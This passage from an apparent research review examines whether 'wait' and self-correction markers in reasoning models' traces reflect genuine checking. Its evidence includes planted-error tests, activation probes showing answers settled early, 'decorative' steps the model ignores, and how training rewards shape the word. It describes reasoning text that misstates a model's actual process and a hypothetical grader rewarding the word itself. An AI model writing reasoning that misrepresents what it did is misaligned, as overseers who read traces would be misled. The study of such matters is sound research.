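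The effect was different when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro queried the model a second time with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent, with larger gains where the model had been uncertain. The second pass turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones.

About 23 percent of the wrong answers became right, and about the same proportion of the right answers became wrong. Accuracy rose because two thirds of the first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model whose first answers were usually right would lose accuracy by reconsidering.

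### Self-correction in thinking and ordinary models

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found that self-correction was a good sign. They compared reasoning ("thinking") models with ordinary instruction-following models, using GPT-4o to label nine behaviors in 15,282 traces from 15 models. Most of the traces were on text or image problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Self-correction, or revising an earlier step or claim, appeared in 21 to 55 percent of the thinking models' responses and 3 to 15 percent of the ordinary models'.

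Nyandwi and colleagues measured how well a behavior predicted correctness by comparing accuracy in traces with and without it. Accuracy was higher in traces with self-correction, by 12.4 points in language models and 20.1 points in models that also read images. It was lower in traces that expressed uncertainty, by 13.9 and 16.1 points respectively, although expressing uncertainty was 3 to 7 times as common in thinking models as in ordinary ones.

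Comparing attempts at the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Across eight attempts at each of 250 MATH-500 problems, accuracy was 27 points higher in attempts with self-correction for a thinking model, and 8 points higher for its ordinary counterpart. The thinking model's accuracy was almost the same whether or not it expressed uncertainty. "Wait" can introduce either behavior, so a grader who counts the word mixes a good sign with a neutral or bad one.

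Self-correction mattered most in traces where GPT-4o had found at least one reasoning failure. Among these, traces with self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end in a right answer. A right answer didn't always require a repair, because the failures included skipped steps and lucky guesses, so this difference isn't a repair rate. In a separate comparison of image-reading models, the overall accuracy difference fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion, although the larger thinking model corrected itself in 61 percent of its responses.

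The positive result seems to contradict that of d'Aliberti and Ribeiro, who also compared attempts at the same mathematics problems, but the two labels cover different behavior. Revising a step usually means the model has found a specific mistake, while abandoning a strategy may mean it is stuck. The models also differed in size and training. Finally, GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labeled traces for Nyandwi and colleagues, which may have made it more likely to find corrections in traces that reached that answer.

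### Errors planted in the model's own text

None of these comparisons shows whether a marker causes corrections. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting the same wrong solution either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continued. If a model fixes the error only when it is in the user's message, it has the necessary knowledge but doesn't apply it to its own text.

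Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

It averaged 64.5 percent across 14 models without reasoning training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 percent. The table gives the average accuracy on the three sets of problems.

| | Very simple questions | Grade-school problems | Harder mathematics |
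|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's text | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| The same, followed by "However" | 90% | 60% | 44% |
| The same, followed by "But" | 92% | 61% | 43% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
| Error in the user's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |

The 89.3 percent figure refers to the blind spot, not to all uncorrected errors. On the harder mathematics, "Wait" reduced the share of wrong final answers from 80 percent to 50 percent, closing most of the gap with the models' accuracy on errors in the user's message.

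Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without the added word. Tsui also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Over 98 percent of these traces were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correction. This result is more hopeful than that of Kang and colleagues, but the planted errors were ones the models could often recognize.

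Models have more trouble catching errors they made themselves. When Tsui took such errors from three small models and moved them to the user's message, the models corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. The low repair rates on the AIME may have the same cause. Every problem in Tsui's benchmark contains an error, so a high score doesn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer, as it did in the second pass that d'Aliberti and Ribeiro tested.

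### Why a useful word can be weak evidence

Kim and colleagues distinguish two triggers for a correction. In an evidence-based correction, the model sees a clear sign of error, such as a negative length or a contradiction. In a suspicion-based correction, it revisits its reasoning without such a sign, often after a phrase like "let me double-check". In four reasoning models, suspicion triggered 22 to 35 percent of the corrections that led from a wrong path to a right answer.

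Most of the models' doubts about their own reasoning were mistaken. Kim and colleagues sampled 80 responses from each model and had GPT-5 judge whether the reasoning had gone wrong at the point where the model expressed doubt. GPT-5 found an error in an average of 24.4 percent of cases, ranging from 15.8 percent for Qwen3-14B to 37.3 percent for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

Yet expressing doubt helped. Kim and colleagues cut failed traces short and let the model continue, but they sometimes first inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15 percent of the failed traces recovered with such a phrase. When the cut came late in the trace, almost none recovered without one. In another test, blocking nine words, including "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", lowered accuracy by around 10 percent in two reasoning models, even though the models sometimes wrote "hold on" instead.

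A word can cause corrections and still be a poor sign that one took place, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 of 100 traces contain an error. The model writes "wait" in 16 of these and in 48 of the 80 traces without errors, so the word is justified a quarter of the time, about the rate Kim and colleagues found. Assume also that "wait" leads to a correction in half of the traces with errors, and that no error is corrected without it.

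| | With "wait" | Without "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound throughout | 48 | 32 |
| Went wrong, repaired | 8 | 0 |
| Went wrong, not repaired | 8 | 4 |

"Wait" helps the model, since accuracy would fall from 88 to 80 percent without it. But only 8 of the 64 traces with "wait" (12.5 percent) contain a repair. The word is useless as a sign of a right answer, because 87.5 percent of the traces with it end correctly, compared with 89 percent of those without it. In lens model terms, its validity is about 0.22 for whether a repair occurred and about −0.02 for whether the final answer is right.

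The difference arises because the effect of "wait" depends on what happens after an error, while its value as evidence also depends on how often the model writes it when there is no error. Tsui measured the effect by giving every trace an error. A grader sees traces with and without errors and usually can't tell which is which. Checking whether the result changes after "wait" would help, because every repair changes the result, but the grader would still have to work out whether the new result is better.

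## Reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer

A model that writes "wait" and then keeps its answer may still have settled a real doubt. To find out, researchers need to know which answer the model was heading for before the "wait" and how sure it was. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimated both throughout the traces of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. This is broader than performative self-correction because it covers any text after that point, even text that doesn't claim to check anything.

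### Three estimates of the coming answer

All the questions were multiple choice with four options. Boppana and colleagues used three methods to predict the model's final choice, right or wrong, from the part of the trace written so far:

- An attention probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. The researchers trained it on traces cut off at random points.
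- Forced answering stops the trace and makes the model pick a letter at once.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text and names the letter the model seems to be heading for, or answers "N/A".

On held-out questions from MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, the best probe for R1 was right 88 percent of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A simpler probe that read one token at a time was right only 32 percent of the time, so the answer seems to be readable only at certain tokens.

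A probe might also solve the questions instead of reading the model's answer. Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels, and it scored 28 percent, about chance. This control is weaker than it looks, because even a probe that could solve the questions would learn nothing from random labels. Forced answering is better evidence, because the early answers come from the model itself.

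### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the trace, and the monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarize the difference with a "performativity rate", which compares how steeply two accuracy curves rise over the trace and is near zero when they rise together.

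| | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

In one trace, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in one option was over 90 percent from the first step and didn't change, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

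The rate depends partly on the monitor's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told the monitor not to solve the question itself, to treat a review of the options as neutral, and to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early. A monitor allowed to guess earlier might have narrowed the gap. Because the rate compares slopes, a gap that stayed constant throughout the trace would also give a rate of zero.

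Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On MMLU-Redux, the best probe's average accuracy was 55 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained to imitate its outputs), 73 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one, and 88 percent for R1 itself. The smaller models apparently had to work out answers that R1 could recall.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar test to models trained with outcome rewards, cutting traces at ten points and measuring the probability of the final answer at each. On average, this probability rose towards the end of the trace in nearly all the models, so the reasoning as a whole did affect the answer. Because this is an average, the answer may still have been settled early in many individual traces.

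### "Wait" and "aha" moments in confident traces

Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini label the steps where a model changed course as backtracking, realizations or reconsiderations. They separated out the high-confidence traces, in which the probe's confidence in its answer stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of R1's 522 traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 met this condition. The table gives the number of labeled steps per 100 steps.

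| | R1, high confidence | R1, other | GPT-OSS, high confidence | GPT-OSS, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Realization | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Backtracking | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Total | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Changes of course were thus about twice as common, per step, when the model was less sure. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that these changes reflect real uncertainty and are not part of the performance. If models wrote "wait" only out of habit or for show, there would be no obvious reason for its use to vary with the probe's confidence. The same pattern appeared in two models from different companies.

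The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The overall rates, 3.8 per 100 steps for R1 and 8.9 for GPT-OSS, imply that high-confidence traces contained about 15 percent of R1's changes of course and 10 percent of GPT-OSS's. Most changes of course therefore occurred in the other traces, partly because those traces contained most of the steps. But the other traces don't necessarily contain a large shift in belief. They would include, for example, a trace in which the probe stayed at 85 percent throughout.

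These rates allow a rough estimate of the cue's validity as a sign that the model was unsure. Suppose every R1 trace had 30 steps and changes of course occurred independently at the rates in the table. At least one change of course would then appear in 75 percent of the less confident traces and 45 percent of the high-confidence ones. A reader could raise the estimated chance that the model was unsure from 59 to 70 percent after seeing one, or lower it to 40 percent after seeing none. The cue's validity would be about 0.30.

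That is modest but useful. The estimate comes from models rewarded mainly for correct answers, so it doesn't carry over to a model trained by a grader who gives credit for the word "wait". It also applies only to steps that Gemini judged to be real changes of course. Gemini was given "Wait" and "Hmm" as examples but was told to be conservative, so a grader who counts every "wait" would probably learn less.

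The evidence was mixed on whether reconsiderations accompany a change of mind, as distinct from uncertainty. In R1's MMLU-Redux traces, reconsiderations were about twice as likely in the ten steps after the probe's confidence had shifted by at least 20 percentage points, but its GPQA-Diamond traces showed no such pattern. For GPT-OSS on MMLU-Redux, a reconsideration followed 59 percent of shifts, compared with 35 percent of windows without a shift. On GPQA-Diamond, its reconsiderations were less common after shifts. Results for both models changed substantially with different window lengths and thresholds.

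Individual traces can still show a clear change of mind. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, R1 first leaned towards an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38 its reasoning brought up the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction shifted sharply to another option. In general, though, a "wait" in a trace is fair evidence that the model was unsure at some point but weak evidence that it changed its mind at that point.

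### The True Thinking Score

A model can be unsure, write out a check and then ignore the result. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* tests for this by altering a step, defined as one sentence, and asking for the answer immediately. The researchers add a random offset between -3 and 3 to the numbers in the sentence, or delete the sentence if it has no numbers. They then append "The final result is" and measure the probability of the model's original answer.

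They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True Thinking Score of a step is

TTS = ½ ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| )

where

- y is the answer the model gave after its full trace;
- C is the text before the step, and C′ is the same text with altered numbers;
- s is the step, and s′ is its altered or deleted version.

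The first difference is large if the answer depends on both the step and the ones before it. The second is large if the step can produce the answer even when the earlier steps are wrong, as a good second calculation should. Earlier tests altered only the step, so a working check could look as if it did nothing.

Multiplying 17 by 24 shows why both differences matter. The table gives invented probabilities that the model answers 408 after writing its second calculation.

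| | First calculation intact | First calculation altered |
|---|---|---|
| Second calculation intact | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Second calculation altered | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The differences are 0.04 and 0.80, which average to a score of 0.42. The first kind of test alone would have given the check a score of only 0.04. If the second calculation had no effect on the model's answer, the two rows would be identical and the score would be 0.

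Most steps score very low. On AIME problems, the steps of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 averaged about 0.03. Only 6.4 percent scored above 0.3, and 2.3 percent scored above 0.7. The 0.7 cutoff would exclude even a perfect backup check, which can score only 0.5 because it matters only when the earlier work is wrong. Such a check would pass the 0.3 cutoff, but few steps did.

The study calls steps with almost no effect "decorative". They were about as common on the AIME problems as on easier mathematics. This is compatible with the finding that reasoning is more genuine on hard questions, because the two measurements differ. Even if a model can't know the answer to a hard problem before working through it, many of the sentences it writes along the way may do nothing to bring it closer.

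### Self-checks that the model ignores

For self-verification steps, the study uses a strict cutoff of 0.005. About 12 percent of the Qwen model's steps fell below it, as did 21 percent of the steps from Nemotron, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one example, after finding that the side of an octagon is about 4.142 inches, the Qwen model writes, "Wait, but let me compute" the value "more accurately". It gets 4.1421356 and rounds to 4.14 as before.

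Most self-checks therefore scored above the 0.005 cutoff, but not necessarily by much. In a separate test with Nemotron, steps scoring below 0.03 behaved much like steps scoring zero, so the cutoff may miss some checks that the model hardly uses.

That test used steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations as it processes a text. The researchers took the average difference between activations at steps with very high scores and those at steps with a score of zero. On AMC problems, they added this difference at altered steps that the Qwen model had been ignoring. Its answer became wrong in 55 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent when they added a random direction of the same size. These figures are for the most responsive layer of the network, but they suggest that the score at least partly reflects whether the model uses a step.

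The researchers then studied self-checks that were correct but had no effect. They altered the earlier steps until the model gave a wrong answer despite the check. Steering the model at the words of the check restored the right answer in up to 52 percent of these cases. This suggests that the text of the check often contained what the model needed, but the model had not used it. Readers could not have learned this from the trace, because the check itself was correct.

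The score accounts for a step that matters jointly with earlier ones, but it gives no credit for what a step leads to, because the model has to answer immediately. "Wait, let me check that" contains no number and can hardly change an immediate answer, even if the calculation that follows it corrects a mistake. Resampling, as in the advantage estimates, does credit such a step, because the model goes on reasoning. The offsets may also make a sentence visibly wrong, and if the model noticed the mistake and ignored the sentence, it would seem not to be using it. The study describes its method as approximate and not a definitive test of internal reasoning.

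Whether a step counts as decorative also depends on the formula. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measures a step's necessity by whether removing it changes the answer, and reports necessity below 18 percent in general-purpose models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. Its combined score multiplies necessity by one minus sufficiency, so a reliable second calculation, which is sufficient but not necessary, would lower that score but raise the True Thinking Score. Removing a step usually leaves these models' answers unchanged, which could mean either that the step did nothing or that it was usefully redundant.

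### Whether the model relies on the decoded answer

Even if a probe can read an answer from a model's activations, the model might not be relying on that answer yet. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether five small models without reasoning training relied on such early answers. On most of their yes-or-no tasks, a probe applied just before the reasoning began predicted the final answer well. Steering the activations along the probe's direction flipped the answer more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions did. The early answer, or something closely tied to it, therefore influenced the final one in these models.

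The result was different for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probe predicted its answers well on only one of the four tasks, spotting anachronisms in sentences about history, and even there steering had a negligible effect. Cox and colleagues speculate that reasoning models depend more on the text they write. Their steering method may also have been too weak for this model. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about *Reasoning Theater*, which studied a larger model of the same family and didn't test whether changing the decoded answer would change the final one.

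An early answer can also be provisional. On the anachronism task, Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning of the five smaller models with three dots, and only 2 to 14 percent of the answers changed, compared with 52 to 78 percent when they substituted misleading reasoning. The models didn't need their reasoning to reach the answer, but contrary reasoning could still change it. So even when a model is confident at the start of a trace, a later check may still affect its answer.

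In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence of idle text. They examined nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At each step, they used the model's own output layer to read the probability of the correct answer from the activations, and compared this with whether the answer had already appeared in the text. The two agreed on 62 percent of steps. In 58 percent of the mismatches they detected, the model kept writing while the probability hardly changed.

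Li and colleagues then replaced the text of such steps, which changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Replacing neighboring or random steps hurt accuracy more. They also removed the answer's direction from the activations. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, this changed up to 55 percent of answers on a planning task from right to wrong or wrong to right. This suggests that an answer decoded from the activations can affect a reasoning model's final answer too, although the 55 percent figure comes from 20 problems and the strongest setting they tried.

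A model can need written reasoning to reach an answer and still keep writing after it has settled on one. On the same planning task, the distilled model got 98 percent of the problems right, yet its activations and its text matched on only a third of the steps. Across five models, written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most where this match was lowest, though the planning task accounts for much of that correlation.

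Li and colleagues also gave the traces to three language-model judges, which saw only the text. The judges largely agreed with one another, but they labeled 82 percent of the cases as settling on an answer too early rather than as continuing afterwards. A model that settles early and keeps writing fits both labels, so the judges may have been less wrong than this suggests. Still, their agreement did not guarantee that they had identified what the activations showed.

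A developer with access to the activations could check a written self-correction by comparing the probe's estimate before and after it. A large shift would be evidence that the correction was real, while little or no change would suggest that the check had found nothing or that the model had ignored it. The developer would still have to alter the earlier steps to tell which. Probes also need answers they can predict, such as one of four letters, and they don't always transfer well. The probes that Boppana and colleagues trained on MMLU-Redux also gave reliable confidence levels for R1 on GPQA-Diamond, but they were overconfident for GPT-OSS.

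### Habit or display

A model that keeps writing after it has settled on an answer may not be trying to impress a grader, even if the extra text has no effect on the answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced Qwen3 models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point in only 32 percent of queries, and after the last change the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. On one task, choosing a software tool from a list, the answer almost never changed. A model that reasons at length on every task would produce this pattern without having learned to impress a grader.

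Outcome rewards can encourage this habit because they don't penalize extra text. Boppana and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers are expected to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say no more than necessary. Rewarding correct answers encourages a model to keep its reasoning relevant and mostly true, since that helps it answer correctly, but doesn't encourage it to be brief or to say when it has already settled on an answer.

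In *Reasoning Theater*, a summary of their work on Goodfire's website, the researchers note that a model optimizing only for accuracy could rationally keep reasoning when it is already confident. They tested the effect of stopping early by ending R1's traces once the probe reached 95 percent confidence and taking the probe's prediction as the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, this saved a third of the tokens with no loss of accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, it saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. Some of that loss may be due to errors by the probe, but if the rest of the trace prevents even a few mistakes, an outcome reward will favor writing it.

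Goodfire also states that it does not use "performative" to mean that the models are being deceptive. The term describes a mismatch between the text and the activations, which can come from habit as easily as from writing for show. The probes and the True Thinking Score cannot tell which, because the experiments never varied who would read the trace or what a reader would reward.

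## The word "wait" when training rewards only correct answers

A model that learns to write "wait" because a grader rewards the word should use it differently from a model rewarded only for correct answers. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training of open models to find out where it comes from, how training changes its frequency and whether it signals an error.

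### The "aha moment" and its early critics

The best-known claim about "wait" comes from *DeepSeek-R1*, which calls the word's sudden increase in R1-Zero's traces an "aha moment" and credits it to reinforcement learning. Three experts listed ten reflective words, including "wait", "however", "but" and "check", and DeepSeek counted them throughout training. The total rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

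Critics soon replied that the model hadn't learned such phrases from reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. This base model, trained only to continue text, already wrote "Aha!" and, in one response, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It could have picked up such phrases from its training text. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this text included much written reasoning, as well as web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models.

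Longer responses may also explain part of the increase. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, close to the spike in "wait", and did not adjust its word counts for length. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct responses were about eight times as long as the base model's. The ten reflective words may therefore have become no more frequent relative to response length, although the comparison is rough because the counts and the lengths come from different sets of responses. Length alone is unlikely to explain how "wait" went from nearly absent to common.

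Liu and colleagues also tested whether R1-Zero's responses were more accurate when they contained reflection. They chose questions on which the model sometimes reflected and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. To identify reflection, they combined a language model's labels with a short list of phrases such as "recheck" and "think again". They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives.

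The ability to correct errors can also develop separately from the habit of writing "wait." *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce R1-Zero in which the model learned complex self-correction but never adopted the "wait, wait" style. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, reports that self-correction starts to appear during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers planted errors in written reasoning, added "Wait," and gave the result to unfinished versions of the OLMo-2 models. In 231 of 240 combinations of model version and dataset, the model reflected on an error at least once. That is a low bar, but accuracy also rose steadily with more pre-training. Yet the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model rarely writes "wait" on its own, only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens by Kou and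 colleagues' count.

### Where the word comes from

Kou and colleagues counted "wait" in responses to MATH-500 problems and treated it as absent if it occurred fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. They examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that used outcome rewards and started from base models whose responses lacked the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained absent in 17 of the runs.

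Part of the gain in accuracy comes from learning to answer in the required format. Qwen2.5-32B scored 35.8 percent with one prompt and 10.8 percent with the prompt used to train Open-Reasoner-Zero. Still, Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 91.4 percent while writing "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. In the runs that Kou and colleagues trained themselves, no other reflective opener, such as "hmm" or "hold on", replaced "wait".

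The exception was a model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. After training, it wrote "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself. The base model had written it once in 434,190 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect the habit was latent in the base model, because Qwen3's pre-training included a stage with more synthetic and reasoning data. Their count of 18 excludes runs whose published accuracy they could not reproduce, a rule they added after seeing some low scores. With those runs included, the word stayed absent in 22 of 23 runs.

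Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, by contrast, usually led models to write "wait". Of 14 models fine-tuned this way from base models that didn't use the word, 13 came to write it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The other, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, often began sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Three models built on Qwen2.5-32B show that the word's frequency is a poor indicator of ability.

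| Model | Training | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning only | 91.4% | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

A grader who gave credit for "wait" would favor the second and third models, although they are no more accurate than the first.

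OLMo-3 is a family of models with public versions from every stage of training, so it can show more exactly when "wait" became common. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote the word at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pre-training, and 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. These counts don't show which examples caused the increase. Many of the uses also weren't reflective. A panel of annotators judged 27 occurrences from each stage and found 2 reflective uses from pre-training and 15 from mid-training.

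Readers' preferences can also influence a model's style through fine-tuning data, without a grader. Before the reinforcement learning that produced R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on several thousand of R1-Zero's traces, rewritten in a conversational first-person style because users found it more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. R1-Zero and similar models skip this step, which is another reason to use them as the comparison for a model trained to please a grader.

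### Training can multiply the word or erase it

Reinforcement learning often made "wait" more common in models that already used it. In OLMo-3 RL-Zero, trained directly from the base model with outcome rewards, the rate rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to 17.0 at step 1,900 and ended at 12.4. In the MiMo family, the rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62.

When training rewards correct answers, whether "wait" becomes more or less common depends on other details of the training method. In the released OLMo-3 run, the word's rate rose to 1.58 times its starting value. Kou and colleagues also rewarded correct answers when they trained the same base model, but they used their own recipe, which had no KL penalty. After 400 steps, the rate had fallen to 0.81 times its starting value. When they added a small KL penalty, the result was unclear.

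Liu and colleagues describe one way a training recipe can favor extra text that the grader doesn't reward. The algorithm used for R1-Zero divides each response's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers have the same negative value, each token in a 10,000-token response receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a 1,000-token response. This can let habits that lengthen wrong answers persist. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and a related adjustment, wrong answers became much shorter. The same effect could increase repeated "waits", but Kou and colleagues did not isolate which parts of a training recipe make the word more frequent.

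Kou and colleagues also took a model that didn't write "wait", Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and fine-tuned it on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it didn't write the word once in about 3 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0 to 77.6 percent.

Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had reached the length limit and earned no reward, so training favored shorter responses. But "wait" also disappeared almost completely in a second run with a longer limit. Kou and colleagues conclude that training penalized the word itself. That may be too specific, because training also removed 88 percent of the neutral "Next," openers they planted instead. Much of the loss may have been a general return to the model's earlier style. Either way, the outcome reward did not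 favor keeping a planted "wait" that the model could do without.

### Planting errors to see what "wait" signals

To test whether "wait" signals an error, Kou and colleagues gave models two versions of the beginning of a solution, or prefix: one correct, and one identical except for a single arithmetic error. They recorded how often the models wrote "wait" within the next two sentences, which gave a hit rate for the faulty prefixes and a false-alarm rate for the correct ones.

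The OLMo-3 base model wrote "wait" after 47.1 percent of faulty prefixes and 19.9 percent of sound ones. By the end of RL-Zero training, those rates had risen to 73.7 and 25.4 percent, a much larger increase after faulty prefixes.

The inference a reader can draw from a "wait" also depends on how common errors are. The table shows outcomes for 1,000 prefixes, assuming one in ten is faulty.

| | Before training | After training |
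|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after 100 faulty prefixes | 47 | 74 |
| "Wait" after 900 sound prefixes | 179 | 229 |
| Chance of an error if "wait" appears | 21% | 24% |
| Chance of an error if it does not | 7% | 4% |

After training, a "wait" is only slightly stronger evidence of an error, and about three quarters of them still follow correct prefixes. The absence of "wait" becomes better evidence that a prefix is correct, because the trained model fails to write "wait" after 26 faulty prefixes instead of 53. In lens model terms, the cue's validity as a sign of a preceding error rises from about 0.20 to 0.32.

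In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d') for "wait" alone rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so the word better distinguished faulty prefixes from sound ones. The criterion (c) fell from 0.46 to 0.01, so the model needed less evidence before writing it. When Kou and colleagues counted any self-correction marker, including "hmm" and "actually", d' rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and c fell from 0.11 to −0.24.

They had predicted the opposite for sensitivity, expecting "wait" to lose its connection with errors just as words that become routine in human languages often lose part of their meaning. An outcome reward might prevent this by reinforcing a "wait" after a real error, since it sometimes leads to a right answer. The reward does little to discourage a "wait" after a sound step, which usually does little harm. This would explain why both rates rose, although the experiment didn't test the explanation.

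The pattern did not hold in OLMo-3 Think, which developers fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. The criterion for any marker changed little in the 7-billion-parameter model, from −0.14 to −0.19. In the 32-billion-parameter model it rose from −0.20 to −0.05, which made that model slightly less prone to produce a marker.

The test measures whether the model writes "wait" after an error, but not whether it then fixes the error. The planted errors were all arithmetic, so the results may not hold for a misread question or a bad choice of method. Each series of OLMo-3 versions comes from a single training run, and another run with the same recipe might turn out differently. The study's reinforcement-learning runs covered open models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained with outcome rewards on mathematics in English.

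The word's use also changed in ways that the hit rate doesn't capture. Kou and colleagues compared solutions to one problem before and after training. The base model wrote "wait" 10 times, in sentences such as "Wait, is that correct?" The final model wrote it 36 times, sometimes before restating a value that was already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1." A reader who counted each "wait" as a separate check would greatly overestimate how much checking the final model did.

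### Why a grader who rewards the word could change the result

The OLMo-3 result shows that "wait" can become more informative during training when the word itself isn't rewarded. This corresponds to w = 0 in the earlier illustration of a grader and a trace, where the grader gives the cue no weight. The result doesn't show what would happen if the word were rewarded.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right, and "wait" appears in 2 of the right attempts and 6 of the 12 wrong ones, which is half of each group. If the outcome reward is standardized as in R1-Zero's training, it averages 0 both for attempts with "wait" and for those without it. Training therefore has no systematic tendency to make the word more or less common.

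Now suppose a grader adds half a point to every attempt that contains "wait". The mean score and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Attempts with the word now have an average value of +0.5, and those without it average −0.5. Training will make the word more common even though it has no connection with a right answer. A wrong attempt that contains "wait" has a value of 0, so it is no longer penalized, while a wrong attempt without it has a value of −1.

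This pressure applies whether or not the model has made an error, so it could raise the false-alarm rate at least as much as the hit rate. OLMo-3's gain in sensitivity does not rule this out.

The rate of "wait" in OLMo-3 RL-Zero rose about two and a half times without a grader to please, so an increase alone is not evidence that a model has learned to please one. Researchers who train matched models with and without such a grader should therefore compare the hit and false-alarm rates as well as the frequency of the word.

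### A judge that reversed the trend

Researchers often ask a language model to label reflective behavior because counting words is crude. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), for example, used GPT-4o to find backtracking and verification in responses from different stages of training. Kou and colleagues checked this method against human labels and found that the labeling model can get the direction of a trend wrong.

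The researchers took 60 sentences written by the OLMo-3 base model and by the model at a late stage of RL-Zero training. Ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed each sentence and agreed on whether it revised an earlier step. Two language-model judges labeled the same sentences. The researchers then weighted the labels to estimate how common revisions were in each model's output.

| | Base model | Late in training |
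|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |

Revisions became much more common according to the annotators and gpt-oss-20b, but half as common according to Qwen2.5-7B. The two judges gave the same figure for the late model and disagreed only on the base model, where Qwen2.5-7B labeled too many ordinary sentences as revisions.
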